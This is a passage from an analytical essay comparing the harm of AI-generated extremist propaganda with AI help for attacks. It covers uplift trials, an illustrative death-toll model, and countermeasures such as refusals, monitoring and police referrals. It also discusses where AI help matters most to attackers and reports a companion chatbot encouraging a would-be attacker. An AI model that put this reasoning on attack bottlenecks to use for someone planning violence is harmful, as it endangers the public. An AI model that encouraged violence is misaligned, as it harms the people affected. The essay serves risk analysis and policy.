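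But the benefit depends on which weeks the chatbot saves. Buying materials and testing a device are much riskier than reading at home, which is hard for others to notice. If 1 percent drop out in each of the six weeks of research, and 5 percent in each of the other four, then 77 of 100 people reach the day of the attack without AI and 81 with it. A chatbot that shortens only the research would then make little difference.

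Using a chatbot can also expose an attacker, because the company may notice the conversation, but this only helps if the company acts on it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Security Management reported that OpenAI said the banned account's violations did not show planning credible and imminent enough to report to the police.

The time AI saves may matter most for people who would otherwise have given up. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism told DW that a determined person can find most of the information anyway, but people who lacked time, resources or ability can now get much further. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more common, but expects more of them to involve it. Neither had data on people who gave up, and such data would be very hard to collect.

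### Why instructions fail in practice

A correct plan can still fail if the attacker lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions don't convey. For example, a beginner can read that they should knead dough until it feels elastic and still not know what elastic dough feels like. Michael Kenney, a political scientist, applied this idea to terrorism in 2010, when people feared bomb manuals on the internet. He argued that the internet was good at spreading written technical knowledge but a poor substitute for practice.

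A chatbot might weaken this argument because, unlike a manual, it can answer questions when something goes wrong. Hadley told DW that finding a manual is one thing, but "it is quite another to have a bomb-making coach". A good coach fills some of the gaps in written instructions by spotting mistakes and suggesting what to try next.

A human coach can watch what the trainee is doing, whereas a chatbot mostly depends on the trainee to describe it. Beginners often don't know which details matter, or can't tell that an answer is wrong. Practising with explosives can also kill them before they can ask for more help, as reportedly happened to some Boko Haram members. Repeated purchases and attempts also make them easier to notice. Interactive help is probably most useful where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot quickly and describe.

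### Beginners in a laboratory

Biological and chemical weapons need separate treatment because making them is much harder than using a knife, and they could kill far more people. Even a little help from AI could therefore matter. Researchers have also run more controlled trials of AI's help with these weapons, especially biological ones, than with ordinary attacks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Some could use several leading AI models, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds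 without it.

The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, so the results may depend heavily on how skilled they were at using AI.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of problems. For that set, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that explained the method, and those without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 compared with 0.53). This result is less reliable because the instructions contained an error and the models refused some requests. Still, it suggests that much of AI's advantage may come from finding the right information. If so, AI would add little for an attacker who already had a good manual.

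*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of their usual safeguards. The staff who judged the work didn't know who had used AI.

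Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The table compares this result with Zhang and colleagues' result. The 95 percent interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87), odds |
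| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Success at a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The interval for the three main tasks is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, overestimating both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

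The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data. The researchers' best guess is that AI helped modestly, and they put the probability that it helped at all at about 86 percent. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a higher share of people with AI reached the step than people without it. This extra progress could matter to an attacker who had a year instead of eight weeks.

Both trials used models from about the same period, so newer AI can't explain why the gain was so much larger at a computer than in the laboratory. The difference may come partly from tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to do something. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at the one task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. On another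 task, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55 percent of people managed it with only the internet. With AI, 69 percent did, and they finished about six days sooner on average. So tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier for some tasks than experts assume, and AI may help people overcome it.

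The laboratory trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials secretly, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and many people have since become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

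### Chemical, biological and radiological attack plans

In several trials, people write an attack plan instead of doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes one that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had little relevant training, and each received a scenario that involved at least 100 casualties. Some planned with AI from the start, and others used only a search engine. Some of the search engine group returned for a second day to improve their plans with AI. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

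The experts sometimes thought the AI's instructions were as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate. But radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, were the only type for which the trial confirmed a material uplift, meaning one that was statistically clear and large enough to matter. So expert ratings of answers can mislead, because beginners with excellent instructions don't necessarily write much better plans than they would with a search engine.

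The trial neither confirmed nor ruled out a material uplift for chemical weapons. A plan that experts consider promising could still fail in practice, for the same reasons as any other instructions. The evidence on chemical weapons is also thinner than for biology, which was the main subject of the early trials. Gupta and colleagues report that one of those trials, by RAND, compared 15 teams that planned biological attacks with the models of summer 2023 or with only the internet, and found no significant difference.

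Company trials since then have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite small trials by Anthropic in which two of its 2025 models clearly helped beginners plan how to obtain a biological weapon. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gives beginners material help with biological weapons.

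Reflection's trial can't support that conclusion. It was small, and one participant's unusual score heavily affected the results. Everyone had five hours to write a plan with one of the two models, and nobody worked without AI, so if both models had doubled people's chances, the trial would have found no difference between them.

### Attackers who aren't beginners

Nearly all these trials tested beginners who worked alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks, argues that researchers should measure uplift separately for different kinds of attacker. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. AI mostly gives lone attackers information and help with problems, but their limited skill still holds them back, whereas organised groups can share skills and equipment.

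States probably gain the least in relative terms because they already employ specialists, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could do more harm than a large improvement to a beginner's plan. The review also discusses insiders, such as laboratory staff, who already have access to dangerous materials and can avoid checks that would stop an outsider. A chatbot's refusal is less of an obstacle to them than to an outsider.

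The low success rates in the laboratory are therefore most reassuring about an untrained person working alone. Nobody has published a comparable trial on a group with a few trained members, its own workshop and months to practise. Boko Haram's AI units were much closer to that kind of group.

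## What happens when the two risks are put into numbers?

Researchers measure persuasion in points on an opinion scale and measure uplift by counting correct answers or finished laboratory tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. A simple model can convert both into deaths per year. Most of the numbers it needs are unknown, but the model helps identify which ones matter.

### A formula for added deaths

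Suppose that without AI there would be *A* extremist attacks a year, each killing *L* people on average. The yearly death toll is then *A* × *L*. AI propaganda adds *a* attacks a year by motivating more people, and AI instructions add *l* deaths to the average attack by making attackers more capable. AI's contribution is the new death toll minus the old one:

(*A* + *a*)(*L* + *l*) − *AL* = *aL* + *Al* + *al*

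Propaganda alone adds *aL*, the deaths from additional attacks if those attacks are no deadlier than usual. Instructions alone add *Al*, the additional deaths in attacks that would have happened anyway. The joint term, *al*, covers the additional deaths that need both, which occur when someone motivated by propaganda also gets instructions.

Propaganda does more harm than instructions when *aL* is greater than *Al*. Dividing both by *AL* gives:

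*a*/*A* > *l*/*L*

Propaganda adds more deaths if it raises the number of attacks by a larger percentage than instructions raise the deaths per attack. A 10 percent rise in attacks adds as many deaths as a 10 percent rise in deaths per attack, whether a region has 20 attacks a year or 2,000.

The joint term doesn't affect the ranking, because removing either the propaganda or the instructions would prevent the deaths it counts. It is small when both percentages are small. If each is 10 percent, deaths rise by 21 percent, and the joint term accounts for 1 of those 21 percentage points. If each is 100 percent, deaths quadruple, and the joint term accounts for a third of the increase.

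### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical region with 20 attacks and 20 deaths a year, *A* is 20 and *L* is 1. One death per attack is realistic for Western countries, which had 53 attacks and 57 deaths in 2025, according to *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. The other numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that instructions add 0.5 deaths to the average attack. They then add 20 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year. Suppose also that AI propaganda reaches 10 million people, moves 1 in 1,000 of them to endorse violence, and that 1 in 10,000 of those endorsers carries out an attack:

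*a* = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

Propaganda adds one attack and therefore one death, and the joint term adds another 0.5 deaths. AI adds 11.5 deaths in total, and instructions cause ten times as many as propaganda. The calculation assumes that nobody would have won over those 10,000 endorsers without AI. If human-written posts would have persuaded most of them anyway, *a* would be much smaller.

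Instructions could also help someone carry out an attack far deadlier than any on record, for example with a biological weapon. If AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, that adds an average of 10 deaths a year, although in almost every year the actual number would be zero. This brings the total for instructions to 20 expected deaths a year, compared with 1 for propaganda.

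To match this, propaganda would have to cause 20 attacks a year, or one for every 500 of the 10,000 endorsers. Without the catastrophe, one for every 1,000 would be enough. Under 1 percent of radicals ever commit violence, according to research, so 1 in 500 (0.2 percent) is possible, but the share is probably lower among people won over by a few posts.

Propaganda that strong would double the region's attacks. The increase would be easy to notice but hard to attribute to AI, because attack numbers change a lot for other reasons. In the West, attacks rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024, and had been as high as 176 in 2017.

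### Which inputs decide the ranking?

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The ranges are guesses too, except for the upper limit on the share of endorsers who attack, which comes from the research on radicals.

| Input | Example | Range tried | Deaths from propaganda | Deaths from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 1 million to 100 million | 0.1 to 10 | 20 |
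| Share moved to endorse violence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 10 | 20 |
| Share of endorsers who attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 | 0.01 to 100 | 20 |
| Attacks without AI (*A*) | 20 | 10 to 40 | 1 | 15 to 30 |
| Deaths per attack without AI (*L*) | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 20 |
| Deaths added per attack (*l*) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 to 30 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 0 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 to 110 |
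| Deaths in a catastrophe | 100,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | 1 | 11 to 110 |

The share of endorsers who attack is the only estimate uncertain enough to reverse the ranking on its own. A tenfold increase in the audience would change the result as much as a tenfold increase in this share, but the share is far less certain because nobody has followed people won over by AI propaganda to see how many became violent.

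The ranking can also change if two of the inputs for instructions are too high. Setting *l* at 0.5 makes attacks 50 percent deadlier, but Tricia Bacon guessed that AI improved some activities of some armed groups by 5 or 10 percent. If deaths rose by only 5 percent, instructions would add one death a year through ordinary attacks, the same as propaganda, and the ranking would depend entirely on the catastrophe.

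The best evidence is for *A* and *L*, because several organisations record attacks and deaths. But 40 percent of the West's attacks in 2025 had no known link to a group or ideology, so *A* depends on whether those attacks count as extremist. Studies of influence operations give some idea of how many people propaganda can reach, but not of how many more it reaches because of AI.

The other inputs are mostly guesses. The pooled experiments on radicalizing material provide little evidence about how many people AI propaganda would lead to endorse violence, and there is no reliable way to convert the results of uplift trials into deaths per attack. The chance of a catastrophe comes from forecasters' judgement.

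### A few attacks cause half the deaths

An average such as *L* does not show how widely attacks vary. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37,092 attacks and found that nearly half killed nobody, while the 3.5 percent that killed at least 21 people caused half of all deaths. A distribution like this, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total, is called heavy-tailed.

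Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2006. The average death toll was 4.35, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the death tolls closely followed a power law:

chance of at least *x* deaths ∝ *x*⁻¹·³⁸

Under this rule, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times as rare, because 10¹·³⁸ is about 24. The data included 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, so there should have been about 23 with at least 120 deaths and one with at least 1,200. There was one that large, in New York. Human heights don't follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights did, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

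Researchers usually give the exponent for attacks with exactly *x* deaths, which is 2.38, one higher than the exponent for attacks with at least *x* deaths. Later estimates are similar. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) reports exponents clustered around 2.5 in 273 armed conflicts and 60 terrorist organisations. In 50 of those conflicts, no single event had killed more than 20 people, but Spagat and colleagues warn that such conflicts could still produce much deadlier events. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) uses the same kind of model but acknowledges that casualty data are far from perfectly accurate.

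A few years of records can therefore give a misleading value for *L*. The world's deadliest attack of 2023 killed over 1,100 people, while the deadliest attacks of 2024 and 2025 killed 237 and 120. A rise in *l* would also be hard to notice, because the example's 10 additional deaths a year could come from slightly deadlier attacks every year or from one attack every ten years that kills 100 more people than it otherwise would.

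Propaganda also adds a small risk of catastrophe, because any additional attack could be a very large one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance of at least one attack in a decade as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York. The chance was 4 to 12 percent if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, and 19 to 46 percent if there were 2,000. The ranges are wide because three statistical models fit the past data about equally well.

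Clauset and Woodard estimate that a single deadly attack has a roughly 9 to 35 in a million chance of killing at least 2,749 people. One additional attack a year would therefore add at least 0.02 to 0.1 expected deaths a year from attacks of that size. That is small compared with the one death that propaganda adds in the example, but it grows with every attack that propaganda causes.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

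Past attacks provide little evidence about biological catastrophes. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 chemical or biological attacks in their data. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless extends a power law for such attacks to billions of deaths, which it calls a naive extrapolation. Under that power law, attacks ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare. If there were one attack a year, the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths would be about 0.3 percent.

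With a tail this heavy, the average number of deaths per attack depends almost entirely on the largest attack considered possible. It would be about 600 if no attack could kill more than 100,000 people, and about 140,000 if the limit were 5 billion. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) found that records of natural epidemics fit a power law but fit a less extreme distribution equally well, so they don't settle how heavy the tail is either.

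*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk into steps. Its model estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. It covers individuals and very small groups. Without the AI capabilities in question, it puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent and the expected toll at 2,000 deaths.

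Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance rises to 1 percent and the expected toll to 14,000 deaths, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, AI didn't raise the share of beginners who completed the main tasks, but newer models may do better.

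The additional 12,000 deaths a year are more than twice the worldwide death toll from terrorism in 2025. At the worldwide average of about 1.9 deaths per attack, propaganda would have to cause about 6,300 more attacks a year to do as much harm, more than tripling the number of attacks. Matching the 10 deaths in the invented example would take about five more attacks. So the choice of catastrophe estimate can affect the result more than everything else in the model.

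Surveys of forecasters give yearly chances similar to Righetti's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025.

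However, a later survey suggests that forecasters didn't treat this result as a fivefold increase in risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters surveyed after AI had passed the test still gave a median probability of 0.3 percent for an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2 percent once they learned the results of the laboratory trial. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough.

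The middle half of the initial forecasts in the later survey ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that is 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year, including deaths from laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. If AI-assisted attacks caused a tenth of the total, which is another guess, they would account for 0.5 to 100 expected deaths a year.

### Can a guess decide the ranking?

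In the example, half of the harm from instructions comes from a probability that nobody has measured. If that probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe would add 100 deaths a year and outweigh everything else. Critics can fairly object that anyone could win the argument this way by imagining a bad enough disaster.

Philosophers have studied an extreme version of this problem. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Some philosophers conclude that people should ignore very small probabilities. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting such gambles leads to worse problems, including rankings that can depend on absurdly small differences in probability. For example, with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a risk just above it would count as 10 deaths a year and a risk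 just below it as none.

The catastrophe in the example is also far more likely than the outcomes in these puzzles. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that the term applies only when the probability is very small, however high the stakes. One of Wilkinson's cases has odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, whereas the catastrophe's yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 amounts to about 1 in 200 over 50 years. Ignoring small probabilities person by person would also make propaganda look harmless, because in the example each person it reaches has only a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack.

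A more serious problem is that the probability is a guess. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. But doing so can make the catastrophe term larger. Suppose someone thinks that yearly chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally plausible. The middle value implies 10 deaths a year, but the average implies 222, of which 200 come from the highest value.

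Using the same five values for the share of endorsers who attack would raise the estimated deaths from propaganda from 1 to 22. A single total therefore mostly reflects the most alarming guess on each side. It is more informative to compare ordinary attacks first and give the catastrophe separately, with the range of forecasts.

### When motive and capability affect each other

The formula assumes that instructions only make attacks deadlier, but they may also help more people get as far as attacking. In the earlier calculation about saved preparation time, the number of people who reached the day of the attack rose from 77 to 81 in one case and from 60 to 81 in the other. With 20 attacks a year, that would mean about one or seven more. Before any catastrophe, instructions would then add 11.5 or 20.5 deaths instead of 10:

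21 × 1.5 − 20 = 11.5

27 × 1.5 − 20 = 20.5

Propaganda may also recruit people who are less likely to succeed. From 2022 to 2025, authorities foiled 97 percent of plots involving a minor, compared with 68 percent of plots by adults only, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). At those rates, about one in 33 plots involving a minor leads to an attack, compared with about one in three plots by adults only. If AI propaganda appeals mainly to teenagers, it could lead to many arrests but few deaths.

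Unskilled recruits might also gain the most from practical help. Suppose the one additional attacker in the example would kill an average of 0.2 people without a chatbot's help and 1.2 with it. Propaganda alone would then add 0.2 deaths, and the joint term would add 1. Most of the harm from propaganda would depend on the recruit also getting instructions.

More attacks could also make later attacks deadlier without help from AI, because groups may learn from practice. Martens and colleagues found that the smaller attacks leading up to a very deadly one tended to become more frequent and, after a slight initial fall, deadlier. Groups that never carried out a very deadly attack didn't show this pattern. This difference doesn't prove that practice was the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that *a* and *l* are independent.

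### Riots, state violence and intimidation

Propaganda can also contribute to deaths that don't appear in *A*, because riots and massacres by governments aren't usually counted as terrorist attacks. According to *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, rioting, followed by lynching, was the main form of deadly political violence in the United States for almost 200 years. From 2020 to 2026, three-quarters of deadly incidents were terrorist attacks, so a model of terrorism would exclude the other quarter.

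If the model includes a catastrophe for instructions, it should include one for propaganda too. Suppose AI propaganda adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of mass violence that kills 100,000 people. Propaganda would then add 11 deaths a year, compared with 20 for instructions. Judging by Rwanda, where the government backed the radio station, the chance should be much lower for a fringe group in a stable democracy.

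Counting hate crime and intimidation could reverse the ranking without any more deaths. In the example that includes a catastrophe only for instructions, instructions add 19 more deaths than propaganda. If propaganda also led to 1,900 more assaults, threats and acts of vandalism, someone who considers 100 such incidents as bad as one death would judge the two equally harmful, while someone who sets the figure at 1,000 would still judge instructions worse.

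The German data used by Müller and Schwarz contain about 1,560 attacks on refugees a year, so 1,900 more incidents would be a large increase for one country but a smaller one for a continent. Hate crime can also rise quickly. FBI figures show that antisemitic incidents in the United States increased by more than 270 percent between September and November 2023, after the war in Gaza began. The war is a much more likely cause than AI, but propaganda might turn more of the anger from such a crisis into threats and assaults. Instructions would probably add far fewer of these incidents, because most people can threaten someone or break a window without a chatbot's help.

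## Which risk is easier to reduce, and at what cost?

Working on the smaller risk can save more lives if its harm is much easier to prevent. In the invented example, instructions caused 20 expected deaths a year and propaganda caused one. A measure that removed 5 percent of the harm from instructions would save as many lives as one that ended AI propaganda. But working on propaganda could still be the better choice if the measure against instructions cost a hundred times as much or blocked millions of harmless questions.

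AI companies can make their models refuse harmful requests and watch for dangerous accounts. Social media platforms can remove posts, and the police or social services can deal with the person involved. Each of these measures works better against one risk than the other.

### What a model can refuse

Propaganda is hard for a model to refuse because the text seldom shows how it will be used. A novelist may need a convincing speech for a fictional recruiter, a journalist may want an Islamic State statement in English, and a researcher may need hundreds of fake posts to train software that detects real ones. Much propaganda is also lawful. A post that blames immigrants for a housing shortage might come from a neo-Nazi or an ordinary voter, and a company that refused to write it for the neo-Nazi would have to refuse the voter too. The harm depends mostly on who publishes the post, where and how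 often.

Refusing also achieves little, because propagandists can ask another model or write the post themselves, and the replacement only has to be good enough. Changing what the model writes may work better. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. Such a rule would still let people argue for any policy, but it wouldn't stop propaganda that relies on true stories.

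Operational instructions are easier to define than propaganda, since the test is whether an answer would help someone carry out an attack. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a complete attack plan. But other people ask many of the same questions as attackers for ordinary reasons, such as farmers asking about fertiliser or students asking about chemical reactions.

Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot a borderline chemistry question and ten of them are planning attacks. Refusing everyone turns away about 100,000 harmless people for each attacker. If warning signs in earlier conversations identify five of the attackers but also flag 1,000 harmless people, refusing only those flagged turns away 200 harmless people for each attacker refused, but the other five attackers still get answers.

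OpenAI similarly makes ChatGPT more careful with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes broader limits that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the details are elsewhere online. Teenagers will also no longer get practical details about weapons or security systems, even when their questions seem innocent. OpenAI guesses users' ages partly from their behaviour, so some adults will have to prove their age to another company to get those details again.

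Limiting what a chatbot says about past attacks will frustrate criminologists and historians, and an attacker can find the same details elsewhere. The main benefit may be that the chatbot stops feeding a user's fascination with earlier killers, which is closer to the harm done by propaganda than to the harm done by operational instructions.

### What open-weight models change

A company can't make a model refuse requests once people can download and alter it. This matters more for propaganda than for operational instructions, because propaganda doesn't need a very capable model. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda in 2021, and models that run on home computers can play extremist characters. Losing access to ChatGPT would therefore do little to hinder a propagandist.

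A refusal from a leading company's model hinders someone who needs technical help more than someone who wants propaganda, because weaker models make more mistakes and a wrong answer about explosives can kill the person who trusts it. Refusals by the leading companies can therefore reduce the harm from instructions even if other models answer almost anything. This protection will last only as long as open-weight models remain less capable. It does little to prevent knife attacks, which need hardly any instructions, and helps most against biological weapons, because attackers need the most help with those.

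Open-weight models also prevent monitoring, since a conversation on someone's own computer is visible only to that person. But they don't stop a platform from deleting a post or a relative from calling the police. As these models improve, prevention will have to rely more on platforms and the people around a potential attacker.

### Removing posts and accounts

Platforms are best placed to counter propaganda because they control access to an audience. A deleted account's followers are harder to replace than a deleted post, which a model can reword in seconds. Some evidence also suggests that moderation reduces violence. After Germany began fining platforms for leaving hateful posts up, attacks on refugees fell slightly more in the towns with the most exposure to far-right social media than elsewhere. Nobody appears to have shown a similar effect for chatbot refusals.

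The EU already requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities, as Heath notes. Platforms also share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, so that when one company finds a file, others can detect copies of it. Heath warns that synthetic media can evade this system. Fingerprints identify copies of a known file, but AI can make each copy different.

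Moderation also removes some legitimate speech. A report by the technology industry's counterterrorism forum, GIFCT (2025), lists this as a limit of moderation, along with gaps in some languages and small companies' lack of resources. A platform with an hour to decide has a reason to delete anything doubtful, and a news report about an attack can look a lot like a video celebrating it.

Platforms can do much less about instructions. They can delete a bomb manual, but someone who gets advice in a private chat has no need to post it.

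### Watching accounts

An AI company can also look for patterns across an account's conversations. This is more useful against propaganda than refusing single requests, because a thousand similar requests are more revealing than one. Looking for patterns can even uncover material that didn't involve AI. For example, AI-written posts about the International Burke Institute led OpenAI to the institute's website of copied articles. But the campaign had reached few people, so banning its accounts probably prevented little harm.

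Monitoring can do more against instructions than against propaganda, because it may identify a person who is about to hurt someone, and the company can then tell the police. The Next Web (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees recommended telling the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company's leaders decided that the attacker's conversations didn't meet their threshold. OpenAI banned the attacker's account, and the attacker opened another one without the company noticing.

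After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police and do further work on how it assesses threats. Its policy, set out in *Our commitment to community safety*, is to notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this can apply even if the user hasn't stated a target, method and time, and that trained staff review what the automatic system flags.

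Those 200 referrals cover July to September 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Neither case appears to involve extremism. ICCT found only about eleven AI-assisted extremist plots in almost two years, so most of the 200 referrals were probably about other kinds of violence. They may still have saved lives, but we can't use the total to estimate how much terrorism the policy prevents.

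### The cost of a false alarm

The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter if ChatGPT suggested some of the ideas in his messages. The referral may have saved a child's life if he was planning a murder, but if he wasn't, he was held in custody because of what he typed into a chatbot.

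Because so few users are violent, false alarms would remain common even if people checked every flagged case. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning serious violence. An automatic system flags 90 percent of those 500, or 450 people, and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 50,000 harmless people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99 percent of the harmless cases without missing a dangerous one. The police would receive the names of about 500 harmless people along with the 450 dangerous ones.

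Reviewers would also have read the private conversations of all 50,000. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) identifies privacy violations and distress from false alerts as possible harms of a related feature. People who fear being reported to the police may also stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, or switch to one that nobody monitors. Some of them might otherwise have accepted help.

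False alarms would be much worse if companies reported people for propaganda. Far more people write hateful posts than plan attacks, so police would have to sort through a huge number of referrals to find the few dangerous people.

Canada may turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have procedures for crises involving violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney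 says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

A law that punished companies for missing a threat but not for false alarms would encourage them to report almost everything. It would help to know how many referrals the police considered credible. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures the reports will contain.

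When the police or social services find someone at risk, they can reduce both dangers together. A youth worker who helps a lonely teenager leave an extremist group makes him less receptive to its propaganda and less likely to look for instructions, whichever AI model he was using.

### Talking to someone at risk

Under OpenAI's October changes, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixating on violence. This stops it from encouraging the person, as Replika encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail. But ChatGPT also loses any chance to calm them down, and they can easily find a less careful chatbot.

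Companies therefore need to know how their chatbots should talk to such users. Most safety tests check whether a model will produce extremist material or answer a dangerous question, which reveals little about how it would handle someone who is gradually coming to see violence as justified. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a test for this, which Windeler and Rice describe in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. An AI plays a user who, for example, praises a terrorist attack or defends violence as a response to a grievance, and talks to the chatbot for several turns. Judges then score the whole conversation. The length matters because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

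Specialists, including people who help others leave violent movements, check that the simulated users are realistic. The researchers will also compare AI judges' scores with human scores, using the experts' scores as the standard. They planned to publish results later in 2026.

A test with simulated users can't show whether a good answer would change a real person's mind. In the experiment after Charlie Kirk's assassination, a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories but not support for violence. The test will be better at finding chatbots that make things worse, which is still useful because companies can fix them.

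### What the rules cover

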